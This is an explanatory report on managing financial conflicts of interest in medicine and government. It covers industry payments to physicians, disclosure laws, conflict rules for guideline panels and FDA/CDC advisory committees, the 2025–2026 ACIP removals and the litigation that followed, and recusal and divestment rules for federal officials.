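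Excessive prescribing is more obviously harmful with opioids, which can cause dependence and overdose. Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues (2026), in *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, reviewed ten US studies of painkillers. Of 44 comparisons, 38 linked payments or other industry contact to more prescribing or spending. The other six concerned marketing restrictions, and all pointed toward less prescribing. These counts don't show how large or certain the effects were. Companies may also give more to doctors who already prescribe heavily, which would produce the same link even if the payments had no influence.

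### Open Payments

The US government's main policy on these payments is disclosure. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010, requires drug and device companies to report what they give to doctors. The law originally covered individual payments of $10 or more, and smaller ones if they added up to $100 in a year. Companies began recording payments in August 2013, and the government opened a public database, Open Payments, in September 2014. Anyone can look up a doctor by name in the database, which was not possible in states where companies reported only their total spending to the government.

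Disclosure may have made payments to surgeons smaller but not less frequent. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* uses the fact that makers of hip and knee implants already had to disclose their payments under a 2007 legal settlement. The Sunshine Act was associated with more payments, mostly food and drink, but with a lower median value. The paper's authors consider this a sign that disclosure may be reducing undue influence.

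That is plausible if influence depends on a gift's value, but small gifts may be enough to affect prescribing. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* found that prescribers who received less than $500 a year in gifts prescribed drugs costing $114 per claim on average, compared with $85 for those who received none. Its authors note that companies may have targeted doctors who already prescribed expensive drugs. If even part of the difference came from the gifts, replacing a few large payments with many lunches would not reduce influence much.

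Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, report that earlier studies found brand-name prescriptions fell after the Sunshine Act began in 2013, but only for certain drug classes and regions. They ran a broader test using the law's 2021 extension to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists. They compared about 440,000 of these clinicians with about 812,000 physicians, who had been in the law's payment database for years.

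The extension was associated with a 0.23 percentage point increase in the generic share of prescriptions (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27), or about two more generics per 1,000 prescriptions. With so many clinicians, even a tiny change is statistically significant, and Nadeem and colleagues considered this increase probably too small to matter clinically.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Before adjustment, the generic share rose by 2.3 points among the newly covered clinicians and by 2.6 points among physicians, whose rules did not change. The two groups were already on different trends before 2021, and the estimated effect is positive only after a statistical adjustment that accounts for those trends. About 85% of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions were already generic, which left limited room for improvement, and those who received payments averaged about $500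 a year. Disclosure could have a larger effect on doctors who receive large sums, but this study did not examine them separately.

### When advisers disclose their conflicts

Disclosure could even make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in a laboratory experiment with university students, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, who could examine the jars closely, advised them on the value.

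Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20 if the estimators did not know about this incentive and about $24 if they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than those who did not know.

Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount what they said. They may also have felt that it was more acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. The estimators could not tell how much to discount the advice. Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice, as in the experiments described on Sunita Sah's website.

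Later experiments produced mixed results. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) again found that disclosure could increase bias. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) did not find this in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, so disclosure led to less biased advice.

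Doctors differ from the advisers in the coin experiment, who could not refuse the conflict, would not have to face the estimators again and had no professional duty to them. A doctor can decline a lunch and may treat the same patient for years. King and Bearman found lower prescribing of new drugs in the states that required only disclosure, the opposite of the effect expected from moral licensing. But companies in those states reported to the government, not to patients, so doctors had little reason to feel that they had warned anyone. The coin experiment is more relevant to a doctor who tells a patient about a payment while recommending the company's drug.

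### Disclosure to expert readers

Journals and clinical guideline panels ask authors to disclose their conflicts, partly in the hope that expert readers will judge the work more carefully. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, a randomized trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Some reviewers received the authors' disclosure forms before judging a manuscript, and others did not. The trial covered 3,041 reviews of 1,480 manuscripts.

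Reviewers who received the disclosure forms gave manuscripts an average overall rating of 2.74 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.70 from reviewers who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or for manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict. This is better evidence of how experts use disclosures than a coin-guessing game, because the reviewers were evaluating real submissions.

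Nobody knew which manuscripts were biased, so the trial does not show that the reviewers were wrong to leave their ratings unchanged. Some may have read the disclosure forms and reasonably decided that the methods were sound. But a methods section can look sound even when the sponsor has switched the outcomes or withheld other trials. Reviewers may suspect such problems after reading a disclosure form, but they can't use the form to find them, while a registry entry at least gives them something to check.

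## Conflict-of-interest standards for clinical guideline panels

A guideline panel is a group of experts, mostly physicians, that reviews the evidence on a disease and recommends how doctors should treat it. Most journals ask authors only to disclose their conflicts, but many organizations that write guidelines also restrict what a conflicted expert may do. Some try to keep such experts off their panels, and others let them join the discussion but not vote.

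### How a recommendation widens a market

The American Heart Association (AHA) and the American College of Cardiology (ACC) have written heart guidelines together since the 1980s. The *2026 Methodology Manual and Policies of the ACC/AHA Joint Committee* (Otto, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a panel chooses clinical questions, reviews the studies, writes recommendations and grades each one for its strength and the quality of the evidence. This edition raises the agreement a panel needs from more than 51% to more than 75%.

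One of the manual's examples is a recommendation, in the strongest class, to give SGLT2 inhibitors to patients with a common form of heart failure whether or not they have diabetes. Doctors first used these drugs to treat type 2 diabetes. At the manual's figure of $4,192 per patient per year, every additional 100,000 patients would be worth about $419 million a year in sales. The evidence here was of the highest grade, and the larger market presumably helped patients too. But a panel that favored a drug could widen the drug's market in the same way on weaker evidence.

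Public and private insurers also use guidelines to decide which treatments to cover, according to *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* (Saririan, Bhamidipati and colleagues, 2024). A favorable recommendation can therefore increase sales even among doctors who never meet a sales representative.

### Three sets of rules

The US Institute of Medicine, now part of the National Academies, published standards for guideline panels in March 2011. IOM (2011) asks members to sell any investments that the recommendations could affect, and to give up marketing work and advisory board seats at the companies concerned. Under the standards, panels should have no conflicted members if possible, but exceptions are allowed for panels that can't work without them, for example when the relevant specialists earn much of their income from the treatments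 in question.

The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline-writing organizations, issued nine principles on conflicts of interest in 2015. Schünemann, Al-Ansary and colleagues (2015), who wrote them, accept that some panels cannot avoid conflicts. But according to the American College of Physicians' *Principles address financial, intellectual, and personal conflicts of interest* (2015), nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide whether a panel recommends a treatment or how strongly, although conflicted experts may discuss topics they know well.

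*Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025), the current rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, also separates discussion from voting. A tie to a company is "relevant" if, for example, the company makes a product that the guideline covers or a competing product.

| | Institute of Medicine (2011) | Guidelines International Network (2015) | AHA/ACC (2025) |
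|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | No conflicts | No direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts; if unavoidable, an unconflicted co-chair leads | Relevant ties allowed if not "significant" |
| Other members | Conflicted members at most a minority | Every effort to avoid conflicted members | At least 51% of the panel free of relevant ties |
| Voting | No separate rule | No direct financial conflict among those who decide | No vote on recommendations that the tie affects |

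AHA/ACC's rules for chairs have become looser. The previous version, *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2021), barred chairs from having any relevant tie, starting 12 months before the panel's first meeting. The 2025 version shortens that period to six months and bars only significant ties, such as shares worth $5,000 or more, or fees from one company above 5% of the chair's annual income. A chair who earns $400,000 a year could therefore have accepted $20,000 from a company whose drug the panel is about to judge. The Institute of Medicine's standard would not allow this, although Otto and colleagues describe agreement with the National Academies' recommendations as a goal.

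ACC/AHA (2019) applied a stricter rule to prevention panels, requiring every member to be free of relevant ties from a year before appointment until a year after publication. The 2025 rules do not include this requirement.

### One cardiologist's path through a panel

Suppose the maker of an SGLT2 inhibitor pays a cardiologist $30,000 for advice, three months before an AHA/ACC panel on heart failure first meets. She must disclose the fee and any other ties she or her household had in the previous six months. AHA and ACC staff and leaders look her up in Open Payments, the government's payment database, and decide which ties are relevant. The fee counts because her total from relevant companies exceeds $10,000. She can join the panel if at least 51% of its members have no relevant ties, but she can chair it only if she earns at least $600,000 a year.

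Panel members may not take on new relevant ties until the guideline is published, and they must report any changes at the start of every meeting. Staff review members' disclosures every 90 days and search the database again every six months.

A panelist with financial ties to a company that makes an SGLT2 inhibitor can argue for these drugs as freely as anyone else when the panel discusses them, although the chair may ask her to leave if she seems to have undue influence. She then abstains from the confidential written vote on those drugs and their competitors, and on the company's other products. She can still vote on unrelated matters, such as exercise. The chair and an adviser check that she abstained where required, and the published guideline lists her recusals.

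This process has several gaps. If the company had paid her seven months before the first meeting, the fee would not have counted. If she had owned the company's publicly traded shares instead, she could have sold them just before joining and voted on everything. She is also free to sign a new contract with the company the day after publication, much as the chair of Merck's VIGOR committee did after its last meeting. A permanent committee of the two organizations votes on the whole guideline, and its members take part regardless of their ties.

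At the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service, the cardiologist would normally have to leave the room while the committee considered the drug (NICE, 2025). If she had instead advised the company about an unrelated product, she could declare the fee and take part in the decision, whereas AHA/ACC would still deny her a vote on the company's drug. NICE therefore counts fewer consulting fees as conflicts than AHA/ACC does, but its restrictions are usually stricter.

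The American College of Physicians restricts panel members according to their level of conflict. Medical Xpress' *ACP releases paper on methods for managing conflicts of interests* (2019) describes three levels. Members with a high-level conflict may not discuss, write or vote on the guideline. Members with a moderate conflict may join every discussion but may not write or vote on the relevant topics. Members with a low-level conflict face no restrictions.

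### Conflicted panels and favorable recommendations

All these rules assume that conflicts influence recommendations. To test this, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues searched for studies that compared guidelines and similar documents with and without conflicts in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020). They found 21 studies, including eight on guidelines, and could combine data from four of those eight, which covered 86 guidelines.

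Guidelines with financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favor the drug or device as those without (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.69). On average, nine conflicted guidelines would include about one more favorable guideline than nine unconflicted ones. The interval is wide, so conflicted guidelines could be anywhere from 7% less likely to 69% more likely to be favorable.

The reviewers also combined guidelines with opinion pieces, literature reviews and reports from committees that advise regulators. The ratio was again 1.26, but the interval, 1.09 to 1.44, excluded 1 (no association). The reviewers acknowledged that they had not planned this analysis in advance. It also mixes very different documents, since a panel that follows a set method has less freedom than someone writing an editorial. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* considers only the figure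 for guidelines and concludes that the extent of the influence remains uncertain. That seems right for guidelines alone, although the association was in the same direction for all four kinds of document.

Even a precise association would not prove that the money changed anyone's recommendation. Fifteen of the 21 studies did not adequately account for other differences between the documents, such as the drugs or patients they covered. If companies hire more experts in fields where new drugs work well, panels in those fields will have more conflicts and will also make more favorable recommendations, even if nobody is biased. Conflicts in the underlying trials could also make a drug look better to every panel. Two studies came closer to a fair comparison. Each examined a pair of guidelines, one with conflicts and one without. In both pairs, only the conflicted guideline was favorable, but two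 pairs are too few to settle the question.

Companies may also hire experts who already favor their drugs. In that case, making an expert give up a consulting contract would not change her opinion, but excluding her from the vote could still change the panel's decision. Whether payments change experts' opinions therefore matters more for rules that make experts give up financial ties than for rules that exclude experts who have them.

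The review offers little direct support for the two best-known rules. It found no detectable difference between panels with a conflicted majority and those with a conflicted minority, but it had too few data to rule one out. None of the studies reported whether a conflicted chair has more influence than other conflicted members, so the stricter rules for chairs are based on the reasonable assumption that running the meeting gives the chair more power over the result.

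The reviewers found only one study of an interest other than company money. Among 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with a radiologist on the panel were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (ratio 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). Radiologists often earn part of their income from screening, so this interest may be partly financial, but it would not appear in a database of company payments.

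### Declared ties and recorded payments

Many organizations appear to have broken their own rules. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, published in 2016, covers 41 organizations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 (61%) had issued a guideline in which most panel members disclosed ties to drug or device companies. Some of those ties may have been too small or too remote to count under the organization's rules. The guidelines themselves disclosed the ties, so the organizations could have spotted any violations without a database.

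Panels complied no better with the Institute of Medicine's rule on chairs in a 2018 study by Khan and colleagues. According to an editorial quoted in MDedge's *Guideline authors inconsistently disclose conflicts*, 14 of 18 panels had chairs who had received industry payments.

Researchers find other ties only by comparing authors' declarations with payment records. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a 2021 review, found that 32% of guideline authors across ten such studies had undisclosed payments. Relias Media's *Conflicts of Interest Are Prevalent in Clinical Guidelines* describes a study by Mooghali and colleagues of 270 US physicians who wrote guidelines published in 2020. Only 72 (27%) had disclosed their financial conflicts accurately, and 37% had declared none despite receiving payments.

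More recent figures from Spain are worse. Martín Benlloch (2025), in *Financial conflicts of interest among authors of clinical practice guidelines in Spain*, compared authors' declarations with the payments that drug companies publish. The analysis counted each author once per guideline, for a total of 810 entries. Only 137 entries (17%) had an accurate disclosure, and 376 (46%) had no declaration. The medical societies behind the guidelines may be partly to blame for the missing declarations, since they could have refused to publish without them.

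A payment database helps only if it is reasonably complete. Under NICE's policy, staff should check applicants against the UK industry's register, but doctors can opt out of it. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* cites an estimate that the UK industry reports only 55% of its payments under individual names.

Cancer guidelines in the United States provide some evidence that outside checking can improve enforcement. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN) lets its panelists accept up to $20,000 a year from any one company and $50,000 from all companies combined, not counting research funding, meals and travel. Saririan and colleagues used the federal Open Payments database to check panelists' payments against these limits for the 20 most common cancers. No more than about 6% of panelists exceeded the limits in any year from 2014 to 2021, although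 one received $561,856 in 2016.

Researchers first reported such violations in 2016, and NCCN's leaders responded by restating their commitment to monitoring. In 2014 and 2015, more than 80% of panelists who exceeded the limits stayed for at least another full year, not much below the rate for other panelists. From 2017 to 2020, 34 of the 73 panelists who exceeded the limits (47%) stayed that long, compared with 89% of other panelists. Saririan and colleagues could not determine whether NCCN had asked anyone to leave, but the timing suggests that it had.

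Recruitment did not improve in the same way. Among panelists who joined from 2017 to 2021, 5.5% had exceeded the limits in the year before joining, compared with 2.7% of those who joined in 2014 and 2015. Some of these may not be real violations, since NCCN has said that about half of the apparent violations in its own checks came from incorrect or misleading database entries.

### No before-and-after test

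No published study appears to compare a panel's recommendations before and after it adopted a stricter conflict rule. *The Elephant in the Operating Room*, a 2026 article on payments to surgeons, describes the effect of measures to manage conflicts in guideline development as unknown. The standards therefore rest mainly on evidence that conflicted panels make more favorable recommendations, not on evidence that the rules reduce bias.

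Such a study would be difficult because new trials published between editions of a guideline can be enough to change a recommendation. AHA/ACC could run a simpler test with the written votes it already collects. Recused members could fill in ballots that do not count, and researchers could compare them with unconflicted members' votes on the same recommendation. The comparison would show whether excluding conflicted members ever changes the outcome, but not who was right.

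### Advice without a vote

The main objection to excluding conflicted experts is that panels lose people who know the treatments best. NICE's policy gives the example of a small specialty whose doctors have worked closely with companies to develop new technology. A panel with no such doctors might misread the trials or recommend something impractical.

Letting these experts advise without voting answers much of this objection, because a panel mainly needs their knowledge. They can explain why a trial excluded certain patients or how often a device fails, and unconflicted members can then decide what to recommend. The chair doesn't need to be a specialist either. AHA/ACC chooses chairs mainly for their ability to run a panel, and NICE would not accept a heart failure specialist with a record of publications on the subject as chair of its acute heart failure guideline.

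Panels may also need fewer conflicted experts than they think. Saririan and colleagues cite research suggesting that NCCN's member hospitals may have enough doctors without conflicts of interest to fill its panels.

The weakness of the compromise is that an expert can influence a decision without voting on it. A respected cardiologist who praises a drug for an hour may sway several votes, especially if she believes what she says, as conflicted experts often seem to. AHA/ACC relies on the chair to notice this and ask her to leave, but it is hard to ask a colleague to leave merely for being persuasive. NICE's stricter version can limit her to answering the committee's questions, so the panel can still use her knowledge but she has less chance to argue for the drug.

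## Recusal and exclusion on drug and vaccine advisory committees

Medical societies mostly write their own conflict rules for guideline panels, but a federal criminal law covers the outside experts who advise the US government on drugs and vaccines. The law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars government employees, including these part-time advisers, from working on matters that could affect their own finances. An adviser with a conflict must recuse themselves unless the agency grants a waiver.

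### How the FDA's committees vote

The FDA's advisory committees consist mainly of academic physicians and scientists. In the early 2000s, a typical drug meeting had nine committee members and four voting consultants. They heard from the company, FDA staff and a few members of the public, then often voted on questions such as whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA sets the questions and does not have to follow the answers, but it usually does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that when the agency disagreed with its advisers, it was more likely than they were to favor approval.

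Before a meeting, each voting participant lists investments, jobs, patents and grants, along with any consulting or speaking work from the past 12 months. The FDA then decides whether the person can take part fully, can attend without voting or must stay away. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, in the mid-2000s the agency based waivers, which let members with conflicts take part, on whether the stake was too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity and whether the agency's need for the member outweighed the conflict. Members were automatically excluded if they had invested more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, in an affected company.

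These waivers drew criticism after Merck withdrew Vioxx. The FDA had given them to four of the six members of the committee that recommended approving the drug in 1999, according to the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), a report from George Mason University. Congress responded in the same 2007 law that made trial registration compulsory. The law limited how many conflicted members could serve and lowered the largest stake eligible for a waiver. The Obama administration tightened the policy further from 2009, and Congress relaxed the rules in 2012.

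### Recounting votes without conflicted members

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members' appearances led to recusal. Lurie and colleagues worked with Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over its disclosure practices.

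Only 76 meetings had a yes-or-no vote on a specific product that the researchers could use. Members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely as their colleagues to vote for the drug (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If 60% of members without ties favored a drug, about 66% of those with ties would have done so. (The article describes this as a 10% greater chance that the whole meeting would favor the drug, but the ratio compares individual votes.)

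Members with ties to a competitor were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the sponsor's drug, which seems to go against their financial interest. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any industry tie may indicate a favorable attitude toward industry in general. For ties to the sponsor, the ratio was 0.74, based on only 11 meetings, and the interval of 0.39 to 1.39 is consistent with a substantial effect in either direction.

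The researchers then recounted the votes without those of the conflicted members, and no result changed from favorable to unfavorable or the reverse. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the FDA took this as proof that its conflict policies were working.

The recount had little chance of changing a result, though. Thirty-four of the 76 votes were unanimous, and most of the other results could have changed only if the vote was close. If three of a committee's 13 voters have conflicts and all three vote for the drug, removing them turns a 7–6 vote in favor into a 4–6 vote against, and an 8–5 vote into a tie. A 9–4 vote becomes 6–4, which still favors the drug.

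Removing conflicted members would also have made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight. This imbalance is partly arithmetic and does not by itself show bias. Lurie and colleagues measured the margin in votes, so removing three people from a 12–0 decision reduces it from 12 to 9 even though everyone agreed.

The recount also assumes that the remaining members would have voted the same way if their conflicted colleagues had never joined the discussion. Committees with more conflicted members showed no sign of favoring drugs more often, but this is only weakly reassuring because there were so few meetings. A real exclusion rule would also fill the empty seats with other people, and we can't know how they would have voted.

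A 2005 meeting on three COX-2 inhibitors, the class of painkillers that includes Vioxx, had a very different result. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of marketing them, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting took place just after the study period, but the study would have excluded it anyway because the FDA did not classify it as product-specific.

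A larger analysis by the Searle Civil Justice Institute, covering 316 meetings from 1997 to 2012, found that removing every conflicted member would have changed five results, three in the drug's favor and two against it. The institute's board included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, so its sympathies differed from Public Citizen's, but both groups found that exclusion would seldom have changed the outcome, assuming the other members had voted the same way.

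### Ties to one company or to several

From 2002 to 2012, 89% of conflicts on these committees involved a competitor of the company whose drug was under review, and 25% involved the company itself, with some members tied to both. A study that combines all conflicts therefore mostly measures the effect of financial ties to competitors. This may explain why the institute found that experts with conflicts voted for approval almost as often as those without (64.2% of the time versus 62.6%). In 2009, ERG, a research firm that the FDA had commissioned to study the question, also found no significant relationship.

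*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It estimated separately how each kind of tie changed the odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with having no ties. The last column of the table converts those odds into percentages for a hypothetical drug that 60% of members without ties would support.

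| Member's ties | Odds ratio | P-value | Share voting for the sponsor (example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Sponsor only, on its advisory board | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

The Milbank Quarterly's 2014 press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, reports that members who owned shares only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were also more likely to vote in its favor. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to vote for the sponsor than members without ties.

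A plausible explanation is that the influence of payments from rival companies partly cancels out. If a committee member advises two makers of diabetes drugs, approving one company's drug may hurt the other. A member with a single client has no competing client to consider, and may also depend more on keeping that client.

The effect was statistically significant in one group and not in the other, but the published figures imply that a gap of this size between the two groups could easily be due to chance. The advisory board result is more striking but also imprecise, since its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 15.

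As with guideline panelists, companies may choose experts who already like their drugs. Whether or not a seat on the sponsor's advisory board changes votes, a waiver policy based mainly on dollar amounts could target the wrong people. It might exclude someone with large fees from five companies and admit someone who received a small fee for sitting on that board.

### After waivers became rarer

Conflicts became less common after 2007. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie, 2025) reports that an average of 9.1% of voting attendees on the FDA's vaccine committee had conflict-of-interest waivers from 2000 to 2007. The share stayed below 4% from 2010 to 2024 and was zero in ten of those years.

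The 2007 limits probably contributed to the decline in conflicts at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but conflicts also fell where the limits did not apply. On the vaccine committee of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the share of attendees reporting conflicts fell from 27.8% in 2000–2007 to 13.1% in 2008–2015. The FDA figures count waivers, so they would fall even if the agency kept appointing conflicted experts but made them recuse themselves. Recusals on the FDA's vaccine committee averaged 7.4% from late 2012 to 2024.

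The head of the FDA's drug center said the near-ban on conflicted members had made it hard to fill vacancies with people experienced in highly technical fields, and a coalition of 80 patient groups lobbied Congress to loosen the rule. But Lurie and colleagues had found that seven of the 16 drug committees had conflict rates at or below 20% even before the limits, so the shortage may have been serious only in some specialties.

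In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that after Congress effectively excluded conflicted members from FDA drug committees, the committees' average expertise dropped sharply and votes for approval increased. If conflicted members had been pushing committees toward approval, removing them should have reduced those votes. They also found that members' expertise predicted their votes better than their financial ties did.

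Companies may have brought better drugs to the committees, so more votes for approval do not necessarily mean worse advice. Researchers could check by comparing the votes with the drugs' later outcomes, such as safety warnings and withdrawals. Still, the finding suggests that excluding an expert can change a vote by removing knowledge as well as bias.

The rules also focus less on people who are not scientific experts. Committees include patient and consumer representatives, and the Searle institute found that 86% of patient representatives with conflicts voted for approval, compared with 68% of those without, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that these representatives may also belong to advocacy groups funded by drug companies,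 a type of tie the FDA has scrutinized less. Members of the public who speak at the meetings do not have to disclose their ties. In Lurie's sample, 37% of them volunteered a financial conflict, and sponsors had flown speakers to meetings in 47 instances.

### Industry employees and the vaccine committee

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving as official committee members wherever the law allowed. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said their membership suggested a "cozy relationship" that concerned many Americans. Company employees could still attend and present their views.

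Banning industry representatives from FDA advisory committees seems unlikely to affect many decisions. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* points out that these representatives have no vote and that a 1997 law requires industry involvement. A member without a vote can still sway a discussion, which is a reasonable argument for the ban, but the company whose drug is under review already makes its case to the committee.

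A much larger dispute began that June, when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the CDC committee that recommends who should receive approved vaccines. Its recommendations affect insurance coverage, and it decides which vaccines a federal program covers for children. Kennedy wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and was "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine," according to BioSpace's *Conflicts of Interest in Vaccine Committees Have Been Plunging for Decades*. CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers* reports that he considered a "clean sweep" necessary to restore public confidence.

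At his confirmation hearing, Kennedy said that 97% of ACIP's members had conflicts. Accounts of where he got this number differ. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie refer to a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traces it to a 2009 audit that found omissions on disclosure forms across all of the CDC's advisory bodies. An incomplete form does not necessarily hide a conflict, and neither the report nor the audit could show how many members had conflicts in 2025.

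Two months after the removals, Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie reported in *JAMA* that the share of ACIP attendees declaring a conflict had fallen from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. From 2016 to 2024 it averaged 6.2%, or fewer than one voting attendee per meeting. Most of these conflicts involved research funding, and less than 1% of attendees reported consulting fees, shares or royalties. Kanter (formerly Pham-Kanter) and Lurie had led the two best-known studies of conflicts at the FDA, so they are unlikely to have been defending the committees out of habit.

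Kennedy's criticism would have been much stronger in 2000, but some doubts about the later figures remain. Members report their own ties, and the 2009 audit found that CDC advisers did not always complete the forms. ACIP expects members with a current conflict to stay out of discussions and votes on the product concerned. From 2000 to 2024, 13.5% of members reported conflicts, but the average recusal rate was only 1.3%. Past ties or vaccines that were not up for a vote may explain the difference, but the published figures cannot confirm this or show whether ACIP's recommendations were unbiased.

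Even so, the remedy was far broader than the documented problem. Kennedy could have removed only the few members with substantial current ties, or enforced recusal more strictly. Experts quoted in BioSpace's *Experts Say Axed ACIP's Conflicts of Interest Are 'a Red Herring'* said the committee had long managed its conflicts appropriately. In *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices at a Crossroads* (2025), former members warned that the sudden change could make vaccines harder to get and put families at risk of preventable disease.

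### The court case over the new members

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. He found that Kennedy had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership, and had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people. Only about six of the 15 new members had meaningful experience for the job, according to History of Vaccines, an educational website.

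The ruling concerned the replacements' qualifications and the committee's balance, so it did not settle whether the former members' conflicts had justified removing them. It does illustrate a weakness of exclusion as a safeguard, because the official who disqualifies members over conflicts may also choose their replacements. People with no financial ties can still lack expertise or have strong prior opinions.

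Murphy also set aside the new committee's votes, including one that weakened the recommendation to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B, and blocked a CDC decision to recommend fewer routine childhood vaccines. The government appealed only the part of the ruling about the appointments, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). Its lawyers wrote in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026) that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system." They argued that ACIP could not meet because the court might block any new appointees too.

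At a hearing on October 6, the appeals judges questioned the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain what legal authority Murphy had to block the appointees. A lawyer for the medical groups replied that the order protected public health. By then ACIP had canceled two meetings and seemed likely to cancel a third.

The appeals court appears not to have ruled by November 10, when the IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) described the effects of the stalemate. Its publisher, the Infectious Diseases Society of America, is one of the groups that sued. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said the committee could not address measles vaccination during the current outbreak or update its advice on seasonal vaccines. Medical societies had issued their own recommendations, but Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College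 of Physicians, said they lacked the resources to replace ACIP. The health department was accepting nominations for new members until December 31, under a June charter that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines.

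## Divestment and trading limits for public officials

The criminal law that makes vaccine advisers step aside also covers full-time federal officials. A committee can manage without one member, but a bank regulator who owned bank shares would have to step aside from most of their work. Officials in that position usually have to divest, or sell the asset that creates the conflict. Some agencies also limit what their staff may buy and when they may trade.

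### Recusal, sale, blind trust or waiver

The law, known as section 208, applies when an official takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). It covers the finances of the official and of certain people close to them, such as a spouse. Prosecutors do not have to show that the stake changed the decision. A "particular matter", such as a contract with one manufacturer or a rule for banks, concerns specific people or a definable group. The law generally does not cover policies that affect nearly everyone, such as safety rules for all employers.

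The statute, reproduced in NIH's *§208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), also covers staff of the Federal Reserve banks and temporary appointees known as special government employees. It does not cover the president, the vice president, members of Congress or federal judges. Offenders face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if they acted willfully, according to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a guide by the law firm The Federal Criminal Attorneys. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, which collects federal enforcement records, showed two partway through the 2026 fiscal year on its page *Sec. 208. Acts affecting a personal financial interest*.

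Regulations exempt diversified mutual funds and small holdings, such as $15,000 or less in a listed company involved in the matter. Of the four main options for an official with a larger stake, recusal is the easiest, but it works only if the conflict rarely comes up. Selling the asset ends the conflict and lets the official do the whole job.

A blind trust is a compromise in which the official hands assets to an independent trustee, who buys and sells without telling the official what the trust holds. But the official knows which assets went in. Someone who puts $5 million of Boeing shares into a trust still has a reason to favor Boeing, so the ethics rules treat the original assets as a conflict until the trustee has sold them.

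The fourth choice is a waiver. As with FDA advisers, the agency can grant one if it considers the stake too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. The agency has wide discretion in making that judgment, and it has a reason to grant the waiver because it usually wants to keep the person it has just hired.

### How a certificate of divestiture defers tax

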